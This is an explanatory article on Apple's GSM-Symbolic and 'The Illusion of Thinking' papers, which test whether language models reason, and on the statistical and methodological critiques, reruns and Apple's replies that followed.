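# Apple's GSM-Symbolic and "Illusion of Thinking" papers, and the replies to them

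## What is the dispute about, and who took part in it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Researchers disagree about whether such programs can reason. Two papers from Apple gave the sceptics much-discussed evidence. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) altered grade-school maths problems and found that models' scores generally fell. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave newer models puzzles of rising difficulty and found that accuracy dropped to about zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics replied that the tests themselves had caused much of the failure. Apple's researchers answered in revised versions of both papers.

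The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the argument over how to interpret such scores continues. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus considered Apple's critique alongside AI models' later gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an OpenAI model that, in May 2026, solved a famous open research problem in one attempt. He found that scientists still did not agree on what the models are doing when they produce such answers.

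### Tokens, chains of thought and contaminated tests

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. Anthropic, which makes Claude, defines these in its glossary as the smallest units of a model, such as words or parts of words. According to Microsoft's *Understanding tokens*, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the longer text to pick the next one. An early mistake therefore stays in the text from which the model predicts everything later. Each model also has an output limit, the largest number of tokens it may produce in one response. The limit was 64,000 for the main models in the puzzle study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

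A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Users of earlier models could get one with a suitable prompt, and the prompts in GSM-Symbolic normally included eight worked examples. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Early examples were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and Apple's second paper uses the term "large reasoning model". The developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Shojaee and colleagues measure a reasoning model's effort by counting the tokens in its chain of thought, which are called thinking tokens.

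Data contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which inflates its score. GSM8K, the public set of over 8,000 grade-school word problems from which Apple's first paper starts, is especially at risk because it is popular, fixed and easy to find. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that harder tests were contaminated too. They compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. People scored higher in 2025, which suggests that year's questions were if anything easier, but the models scored lower. One explanation is that the 2024 questions were already in the training data. This was one of the researchers' reasons for using puzzles instead of standard maths tests.

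### Logical steps or familiar patterns

The dispute is about whether language models carry out logical steps when they solve a word problem, or match the problem to similar ones from training and reproduce the kind of working that went with them. A model could show working that is correct in every line either way.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that the models are pattern matching. They grant that a model can match fairly abstract patterns of reasoning, well beyond the wording of a particular text, but hold that this still falls short of formal reasoning. They base part of their case on earlier work by others, such as findings that models do better on material that appears more often in their training data, and that changing a single token of a question can change a model's reasoning.

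Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the process by which an agent, human or machine, "employs logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal". The goal has to be novel because a model that has already seen a question with its worked solution can produce a faultless chain of logical steps without working anything out, like a student who has memorised the answer key. The written answer would look the same in both cases, so only a goal the model has not met before can separate reasoning from recall. They liken the distinction to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands none of it.

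Outsiders rarely know which problems were in a model's training data, since most developers do not publish it. So the Apple teams had to create new ones. "GSM-Symbolic" put new names and numbers into old problems, and "The Illusion of Thinking" used larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

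It is unclear whether a larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle is novel in the sense the definition requires. The full list of moves for ten disks may well be absent from a model's training data, but many textbooks give the method for producing it. Mirzadeh and colleagues connect their definition with length generalisation, the ability to apply known logical steps to larger inputs, and by that standard the larger puzzle counts as novel. But they also exclude "mimicking the logical steps previously encountered", which is close to applying a known method at greater length. Much of the later dispute is about whether a model has failed to reason if it knows the method but makes a mistake somewhere in several hundred moves. The answer depends on how much of reasoning one takes to be reliable execution.

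There is a further gap between the definition and the evidence, because the definition concerns a process and a test score records only answers. A wrong answer shows that the process broke down at some point, but this also happens to people who know how to do long multiplication. Apple's second team tried to narrow the gap by checking the intermediate solutions in the models' chains of thought as well as the final ones. Iman Mirzadeh, who worked on both papers, told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in a private message that people have limits too, but that the process the team saw in the models' thoughts was "not logical and intelligent". Marcus published the message in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, where he also cited work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati which found that a chain of thought does not always correspond to what the model does. Marcus reasonably counts this against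 the models, but it also weakens Mirzadeh's inference, because if the written steps are a poor record of the process, mistakes in them are weak evidence that the process itself is bad.

Others, including Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reject the choice between reasoning and pattern matching. In an essay summarised by the news site The Decoder, Chan argues that people catch a ball using learned rules of thumb rather than by solving equations, and nobody takes this as proof that they understand nothing. He sees generalisation as an advanced form of memorisation that starts with single examples, moves through surface strategies and arrives at broader rules. If he is right, whether a model reasons has no yes-or-no answer, and researchers should instead ask how widely its rules apply before they fail. Apple's experiments are relevant to that question however one defines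 reasoning.

### The two Apple papers

GSM-Symbolic appeared in October 2024 and then at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. Its six authors were Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Hooman Shahrokhi, Oncel Tuzel, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. All were at Apple except Shahrokhi, who was at Washington State University and did the work as an Apple intern. A revised version appeared in August 2025.

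Four of the six, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Bengio and Farajtabar, also wrote "The Illusion of Thinking", with Parshin Shojaee and Maxwell Horton. Apple released it in June 2025 and hosts it on its machine-learning research site. By 2025 reasoning models had become the leading kind, with much better results on maths and coding tests. Shojaee and colleagues took up GSM-Symbolic's question, citing that paper, and asked whether these models were capable of "generalizable reasoning" or were using different forms of pattern matching.

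The puzzle paper drew far more attention than most technical work. It came out just before Apple's yearly developer conference and spread quickly on X, according to VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not*. One widely quoted post said Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models do not reason at all and only memorise patterns. The paper makes a weaker claim, that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Shojaee and colleagues also concede that their four puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

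Objections came just as quickly. A pseudonymous machine-learning researcher on X, known as Lisan al Gaib, argued that the longest puzzles required more text than the models could produce. The VentureBeat reporter asked Apple's team why they had not tested people on the same puzzles, and had no answer by publication. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, thought it premature to say that language models had hit a wall. Some people questioned Apple's motive instead of the experiments, arguing that Apple was behind its rivals in AI and so had an interest in disparaging the technology. Chan, in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, advised readers to see the paper as part of a long line of work, some showing limits of language models and some showing that the limits mattered less in practice than they had seemed to.

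Marcus was the paper's most prominent defender. He took it to confirm an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of data they were trained on and tend to break down outside it. He concluded that language models are no substitute for well-specified conventional algorithms, and that anyone who thinks they are a direct route to the kind of artificial general intelligence that could transform society for the good is fooling themselves. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he added that the result was one more sign that making models bigger is not the answer. Four puzzles can't support such broad conclusions by themselves, but Marcus treats the paper as the latest in a long series of evidence.

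### A joke that passed for a rebuttal

Within days of the puzzle paper, a short comment titled "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" appeared. Its listed authors were Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and "C. Opus", meaning Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which had written most of the text. The comment attributed the collapse to the design of the tests, chiefly output limits and some puzzles that had no solution.

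Lawsen meant the reply as a joke, but few readers noticed. On 13 June 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) presented it as a detailed rebuttal, and VentureBeat reported that Lawsen and Claude "demonstrate" that many of the failures came from token limits. The coverage also disagreed on who Lawsen was. 9to5Mac called him a researcher at Open Philanthropy, VentureBeat called him an independent researcher and technical writer, and Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, called him a non-researcher.

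Lawsen then explained himself in a post, which Kellogg quotes. A researcher in the field had told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about this quality. He now saw that his comment, which he had intended as obvious satire, was impossible to tell apart from work that people hoped to pass off as serious. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," he wrote. He had never made something that went viral before, and he told readers that it had been "kind of scary", The Decoder reported. He also published a corrected second version of the comment.

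Marcus was delighted. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and compared it to the 1996 Sokal hoax, in which the physicist Alan Sokal got a deliberately nonsensical article into a cultural-studies journal. He thought it pathetic that people were still sharing the comment as though it were sound.

The comment's errors count against it, but the fact that it was written as a joke does not by itself. An argument that a language model drafted for a prank can still be correct, and Kellogg, who knew about the prank, said that this one identified real problems with Apple's paper, including the unsolvable puzzle. Marcus had applied the same principle a few days earlier, when some people dismissed the Apple paper because its first author, Shojaee, was an intern. He rightly objected that this was an attack on the person and that the quality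 of the work was what mattered. In the same post, he called the point about output limits, which Lawsen's satire later repeated, a "partial truth" that Apple's team should have dealt with, though he denied that it explained the overall pattern of results.

In November 2025, Apple's team issued a revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" with an appendix that responds to five criticisms, including ones about output limits, unsolvable puzzles and the use of outside tools, without naming the critics. Shojaee and colleagues maintain in the appendix that their main findings stand, but they also removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers, which included the unsolvable ones.

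## Do language models fail simple maths problems when numbers or details change?

In GSM-Symbolic, models scored lower on altered maths problems, and the size of the drop depended on the alteration. Changing names and numbers lowered most models' scores by a few points. Adding conditions lowered the weaker models' scores far more, and adding a single irrelevant detail lowered even the best model's score by more than fifteen points. Critics attribute much of the small drop from new names and numbers to chance and to the new numbers being larger, and the large drop from irrelevant details to questions that a sensible reader could misunderstand.

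### How the test works

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template. Each one keeps the question's wording and solution steps but replaces the names and numbers with blanks. Rules limit what can fill the blanks; for example, the answer must usually be a whole number. They filled every template 50 times to make 50 new tests of 100 questions each. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

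GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, from small open models that anyone can download to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, with the usual eight worked examples before each question. Except for the two o1 models, each model always output its most likely next token, so differences between its 50 scores came from the questions and not from random variation in the answers.

The researchers made two more sets of questions from the same templates. One added one or two conditions that made a problem harder. The other, GSM-NoOp, added a No-Op clause, a statement that seems to matter but is meant to leave the answer unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, all from 2024. Gemma2-9b-it is a small open model from Google.

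| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One added condition | Two added conditions | No-Op clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers barely changed GPT-4o's scores, and o1-preview did about as well on problems with two added conditions as on the originals. Only the No-Op clauses sharply lowered all three models' scores.

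### New names and numbers: how much is chance?

When the researchers changed only the names, most models scored close to what they had on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered the average and widened the spread. The best and worst of Gemma2-9B's 50 scores were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it notable that scores varied at all, since the steps needed to solve a problem stayed the same. They suggested that data contamination, which would help only with the original questions, was one reason for the lower averages.

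The most detailed statistical critique is ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024), by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov. They point out that a model's score on any 100-question test varies somewhat each time. If the model has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, and its answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score (a measure of how far scores typically are from the average) is √(100 × p × (1 − p)). For Gemma2-9b-it, p is 0.791, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Apple reported 2.99, so the scores varied less than these assumptions predict.

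The scores varied less because some templates are easier than others. If a model always solved the same 79 templates and always failed the other 21, it would score 79 every time. Gemma2-9b-it was less consistent than that, solving some templates with certain numbers and failing them with others.

Chance also affects the drop, because the original score of 87.0 comes from a single set of 100 questions. The gap between 87.0 and 79.1 is about 1.9 times the 4.1-point standard deviation, just short of 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Ivanova and colleagues ran a similar test on each of the 25 models and found that three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. When they combined models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

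Apple's own test, by contrast, found significant differences for an overwhelming majority of models. It treated the original score as exact and compared it with the average of the 50 new scores. With 50 scores, that average is accurate to within about 0.4 points for Gemma2-9b-it, so a gap of 7.9 points looks very large by comparison. The critics are right that this ignores the uncertainty in the original score.

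But Ivanova and colleagues' own test is probably too cautious, because it ignores that the original and new questions share the same templates. They acknowledge that a separate probability for each template would be more realistic, but say they lacked the data to use one. A better comparison treats the original questions as a fifty-first test from the same templates and checks how unusual its score is among the other 50. Its score of 87.0 is 2.6 standard deviations above their average, which chance alone would seldom produce.

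Some of the scores that both sides used also look wrong. Apple's table gives the basic version of Llama3-8b and the version trained to follow instructions the same average on the new questions, 74.6, with the same spread, although they scored 61.0 and 74.0 on the originals. The two versions of Gemma-7b also have identical entries. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the models for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, the basic Llama model fell from 55.0 to 47.4, and the basic Gemma model hardly changed, from 48.0 to 47.7. So the basic Llama model's apparent improvement and the basic Gemma model's apparent sharp drop, which are two of the four significant differences in the critics' analysis, look like the result of copying errors in Apple's table.

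### Apple's reply about true reasoners

In the revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the critics are wrong about how reasoning works. They argue that someone who has understood a question does not have a 79% chance of getting it right. They give the example of a test made up of half grade-school and half high-school problems. A pupil who can do only grade-school maths will score 50% every time, so they say it would be misleading to treat each answer as a coin toss.

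They put the point in terms of an original question, o, and a version x of it in which only the names differ. For a true reasoner they expect

P(x correct | o correct) = 1 and P(x correct | o wrong) = 0.

Changing the name in the problem from Sophie to Maria doesn't affect whether a person can solve it. This was not true of Gemma2-9b, and GSM-Symbolic reports a similar pattern in the other models.

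This is a fair reason to care about the spread even when it is no larger than chance would predict. A model that gets a problem right for one name and wrong for another has some weakness that an average score hides. But the standard is very high. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people's results vary too. They think the variation is extremely small on such easy questions, but they did not test any people. The claim that a model is not a perfectly consistent reasoner is also much weaker than the claim that it does not reason, which is what the paper's original conclusion was about. And the argument works best for changes of name, where average scores fell least.

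They concede that anyone who accepts the critics' statistical assumptions should regard the results as not significant, and they leave readers to decide which assumptions are better. They add that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly in the first version.

### The new questions had larger numbers

Besides chance, larger numbers could explain some of the drop in scores. The example template in Apple's paper comes from a question about 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, but the new versions have between 100 and 500 toys and at least 85 bouncy balls. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template could never reproduce the original question, and estimated how the larger numbers would affect a model that set up every sum correctly. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the estimated chance of getting all three sums right fell from 86.6% with smaller numbers to 82.1%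 with Apple's. This is a loss of 4.5 points, compared with an overall drop of 5.9 points in Apple's results. For Llama3-8b, the estimated loss was less than one point.

Ivanova and colleagues do not count arithmetic mistakes against a model's reasoning. They regard working out which sums to do as reasoning and doing them as mechanical. Mirzadeh and colleagues also say they wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic. They reply that the range of numbers did not grow much and that the models could handle it. When they extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's answers, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions.

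Długosz and colleagues settled the factual part of this disagreement by extracting the whole numbers from all the questions. Those in the new versions were systematically larger, by far more than chance could explain. They then reran the experiment on 20 of the open models Apple had tested. They used a statistical model suited to the experiment's design to estimate whether a new version of a question is harder than the original, allowing for each template's own level of difficulty. They repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamplings of the templates to see how reliable the estimates were.

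Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, but the fall was significant for only eight. Running 20 tests makes it more likely that some results will be significant by chance, and after a standard correction for this, only the fall for phi-2, an early Microsoft model, remained significant. Its score fell from 60.0 to 39.7. The fall in nearly all the scores is not necessarily stronger evidence than the individual tests, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those were slightly easier than the new versions, for instance because their numbers were smaller, nearly every score would fall.

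Four of the eight drops were still significant when the size of the numbers was taken into account, but again only phi-2's was significant after the correction for multiple tests. Długosz and colleagues also asked the eight models to write short Python programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2, which had shown the largest drop, then scored about the same on the new questions as on the originals, so its problem seems to have been arithmetic.

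The results for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for maths, fit Apple's explanation better. Larger numbers did not account for their drops in performance, and the drops were no longer significant when Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples. The only explanation they could find was that these models were repeating patterns from their training data, but they caution that a general sensitivity to format could produce the same results.

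The rerun also has limits. It tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the values that a network learns in training. Some scores differed from Apple's by more than 20 points, perhaps because the downloadable versions had changed since 2024. A drop could also have been real without being statistically significant, especially with only 100 original questions to compare against. Overall, the evidence supports a small average decline among small models from 2024, due partly to larger numbers, but not the general conclusion that language models can't cope when the numbers in a problem change.

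### Added conditions

The decline on harder questions is much larger. In Apple's example, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. One added condition lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the total to $18.

With two such conditions, Gemma2-9b-it answered 41.8% of questions correctly, about half its score without them. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that accuracy fell faster with each added condition, while the number of steps grew steadily, and they take this as support for pattern matching. Ivanova and colleagues reply that more conditions require more calculations, any of which could be wrong. But arithmetic errors can't explain most of the drop, because in Apple's data Gemma2-9b-it got 97.1% of its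 calculations right on the hardest questions. At that rate, even a series of six would contain an error only about 16% of the time.

A simpler explanation is that the added conditions made the problems harder as well as longer. A model has to calculate the bill and compare it with $10 before deciding whether to apply the discount, which is a different kind of step from adding up minutes. Apple's team note that a new condition does not always add exactly one step. Schoolchildren might well show the same faster decline, so we can conclude little from it without knowing how much harder the questions became.

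The growing spread of scores is even weaker evidence. Ivanova and colleagues show that chance variation is greatest when a model gets half the questions right, so the spread should increase as accuracy falls from 80% or 90% towards 50%. For Gemma2-9b-it, their formula predicts a rise from 4.1 to 4.9 points. The reported spread rose from 2.99 to 6.00, so the formula explains only part of the increase.

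Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether extra training would help. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added condition. It improved slightly on questions of that kind but got worse on questions with two added conditions. They concluded that more training data would probably not help models to reason. Yet o1-preview scored 94.0% on the questions with two added conditions, and they themselves suggest that better training data and methods may be the reason. One round of extra training on a small model was too little to support a conclusion about training in general.

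### Details that should not matter

The No-Op results are the strongest part of GSM-Symbolic. Ivanova and colleagues were sceptical about the other findings but confirmed that every model did significantly worse on the No-Op questions than on the originals.

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that similar remarks in the training data usually required subtraction, so the models subtracted regardless of what the words meant.

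Other examples vary in how clear they are. In one, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The total is $291, but o1-preview made the hard-to-excuse mistake of taking off 10% and answering $261.90, last year's price. Another question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, the difference between the full prices, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. This mistake is easier to understand, because an "if" clause in a school problem nearly always affects the answer.

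Worked examples helped little. In one experiment, Apple's team put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, before the question. Several models did no better, although a few weaker ones improved a lot. In another, the eight examples came from different No-Op problems, each with a solution that ignored the irrelevant detail, and the two models whose results the paper describes did not improve. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of a deeper problem with reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues point out that it fits poorly with pattern matching, since a good pattern matcher should have copied the example solutions. As a further test, they proposed telling the model that some information may be irrelevant.

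### A rerun with newer models

In an independent rerun in March 2026, experimenters checked whether the clauses were irrelevant. Apple had never released its No-Op questions, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses in the style of Apple's published examples, and got 945 usable questions. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Accuracy fell sharply, by about as much as in Apple's paper.

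The experimenters then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge whether each added clause was relevant. It rated only 117 of the 945 clauses irrelevant and the rest ambiguous or relevant. On problems with those 117 clauses, the models scored at most two points lower than they did without any added clause, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. This was also true of GPT-4o, so progress since 2024 can't explain the result. The experimenters concluded that models use the extra details because they reasonably treat details in a question as being there for a reason.

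GPT-5.5 was right to reject some of the clauses. One stated that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and reclassified them as two-pointers, which changes his total. But it also rejected a clause that gave last month's sale price, on the grounds that either price might be valid. Most people would ignore last month's price when asked about today's, and Apple's question about inflation contains a similar distraction. A model used as the filter may remove the very clauses that mislead models, and the remaining clauses will then look harmless, whatever caused the original failures.

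Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which makes the result a little more robust, but both auditors are language models and could make the same mistakes. The small sample is less of a concern, because a drop of 30 points would show up with 117 questions, though a real drop of three or four could easily go unnoticed.

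The rerun shows that irrelevant details do not always mislead models, and that much depends on how tempting the detail is to use. It does not establish how many of Apple's clauses would have misled a careful person. Giving the clauses to people would be the most direct way to find out, but neither Apple nor the experimenters report doing so.

### How consistent are current models?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested how consistently models answer easy questions, and they cite GSM-Symbolic among the few earlier tests that used variants. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four close variants. The researchers measured how often a model was right on a single try and how often it got every variant in a family right on repeated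 tries.

The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of tasks correctly on a single try. By the stricter measure, under which one mistake fails a whole family of tasks, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the best of them was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some decline is inevitable under the stricter measure, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only about 89% of the time. The weakest models did far worse, and for one of them the gap between solving a family's tasks at least once and solving them every time was 80 points.

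These figures overstate how often current models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from tasks that at least one of five recent models got wrong. They also have little to do with grade-school maths, since mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers and only 12 of the 544 tasks were basic arithmetic. The lasting part of GSM-Symbolic is its case for asking a question in several versions, because even the best model of late 2026 failed at least one version in about one family out of thirteen.

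## What happened when reasoning models were given harder and harder puzzles?

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models from early 2025 or before on puzzles of increasing size. The models solved small puzzles, did worse as the puzzles grew, and failed almost every time beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

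### From maths tests to puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues gave up maths tests because they suspected contamination in the AIME results, and because nobody can make a competition problem harder by a known amount while keeping everything else about it the same.

Both problems affected the first experiment in "The Illusion of Thinking", which compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Both kinds of model got the same total number of tokens, so a standard model could make several short attempts for each long one by a reasoning model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the two kinds did about equally well. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 one. The scores could not show whether this was because long chains of thought help more on harder problems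 or because the newer tests had leaked less into the training data.

A puzzle can grow one piece at a time while its rules stay the same, and a program can check every move. Shojaee and colleagues also say their puzzles avoid contamination, but this is only partly true. In the revised version, they explain that they did not let models write code because the training data probably includes standard programs for solving these puzzles.

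### The four puzzles

The prompt for the Tower of Hanoi numbers the disks from 1, the smallest, and the pegs from 0 to 2. It includes this solution for three disks:

1. Disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2
2. Disk 2 from peg 0 to peg 1
3. Disk 1 from peg 2 to peg 1
4. Disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2
5. Disk 1 from peg 1 to peg 0
6. Disk 2 from peg 1 to peg 2
7. Disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2

The first three moves take the two smaller disks out of the way, the fourth moves the largest, and the last three put the smaller ones back on top. Any larger puzzle works the same way. Moving N disks means moving the N − 1 smaller disks twice and the largest once, for a total of 2^N − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

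In Checker Jumping, N red checkers and N blue ones face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and the two colours have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour into it, but can never move back. The shortest solution has (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves.

In River Crossing, N actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for two or three pairs and three people for more pairs, which made some of the larger puzzles unsolvable. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack. In both puzzles, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of pairs or blocks.

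### How the team ran the tests

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models in two matched pairs: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, the standard model it was built on. They chose these because their chains of thought can be inspected. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, at two levels of effort, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, adds a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

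Each model had 25 tries at each size of puzzle. A simulator carried out each answer's moves in order, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. In the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, a solution did not have to be the shortest one.

The team first filtered out answers that did not follow the requested format. This seems to have removed some of the 25, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with eight disks is 18.2% in the revised version. That could be 4 correct answers out of 22, but any score out of 25 would be a multiple of 4%. With samples this small, differences of a few points between models mean little, but a fall to zero is still clear.

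### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Their scores collapsed at a larger puzzle size than the standard models' did, but on the largest puzzles both kinds scored about zero, and extra attempts did not help.

The June version reported this pattern for all four puzzles. The sizes in the table come from the revised version's replies to critics.

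| Puzzle | Size at which models collapsed | Moves needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks (DeepSeek-R1) | – |

For each type of puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, but length does not explain the differences between types. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about ten. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the satirical reply by Lawsen and Claude, sensibly concludes that a solution's length is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

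As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first used more thinking tokens. Near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, although they were well below the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues found this most surprising, and see it as a limit on how far such models can scale up their thinking as problems get harder. Critics argue instead that the models were reacting to how long a full answer would be.

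### What the chains of thought contained

The team prompted models to write out a complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their thinking. This let the team extract each attempt from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought, run it through the simulator, and record how far into the thinking it appeared.

On easy puzzles, the model often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one later. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to three disks, its attempts tended to get less accurate as it kept thinking. With four to seven disks they got slightly more accurate, and with eight or more they were almost always wrong. This last result adds little to the collapse in accuracy, since a model that had found a correct solution would normally have given it as its answer.

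Researchers call the extra work on easy puzzles overthinking. In one chain of thought the team published, a model solves the two-disk Tower of Hanoi at once, then goes over the same three moves six more times. Some of this is reasonable, because the model flags that the description of the goal seems to be missing a number and twice stops to interpret it.

Output limits can't explain the mistakes in a published attempt at River Crossing with two pairs. The model twice rejects a safe position because it has lost track of an agent who is still on the bank. It then accepts a plan that leaves the first actor on the far bank with the second actor's agent, and calls the result perfect. The puzzle takes only five crossings, and Apple's prompt had already given a correct solution to it as an example of the format. However, a single chain of thought can't show how common such mistakes were.

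### Where the first mistake came

Because one wrong move makes an answer incorrect, the team also recorded where each model first went wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With ten disks, its first error often came at around move 100. It never solved River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and made only about four valid moves before its first error.

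Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models may not have memorised any. They did not test this, and it is doubtful. As they mention, the puzzle is a variant of Missionaries and Cannibals, a staple of AI textbooks, which usually has three people of each kind, a boat for two and an 11-crossing solution. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* warns against overlooking mundane explanations in favour of the hypothesis one set out to test. One mundane explanation here is that River Crossing requires search. A simple procedure gives every next move in the Tower of Hanoi, but River Crossing has no such familiar procedure, and many legal crossings lead to a dead end.

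Models also made their first errors at inconsistent points within the same puzzle. In the revised version, they sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. The June version made the same comparison between 15 disks and eight. The team argue that a model following a procedure should get about equally far with any number of disks, and conclude that the models apply what they have learned inconsistently.

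Comparing individual attempts gives only weak support for this, because a model that makes occasional random slips will sometimes fail early and sometimes late. Typical results are more useful. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the end of the answer. Reasoning models got further than standard ones on average, but their results varied more, and on the largest puzzles the standard models sometimes got further.

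### Supplying the solution method

In the June version, the team also put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, written as pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language. To move n disks, the method moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it, using the same steps for each smaller stack. A model that follows this never has to choose between moves. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this notable because finding a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out.

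The models had almost certainly learned the method already, which weakens that argument. In the two-disk example above, the model produces the same procedure without help. Giving a model a procedure it has already learned adds nothing, and it still has to carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake. The test is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it, but not that they were unable to use new instructions.

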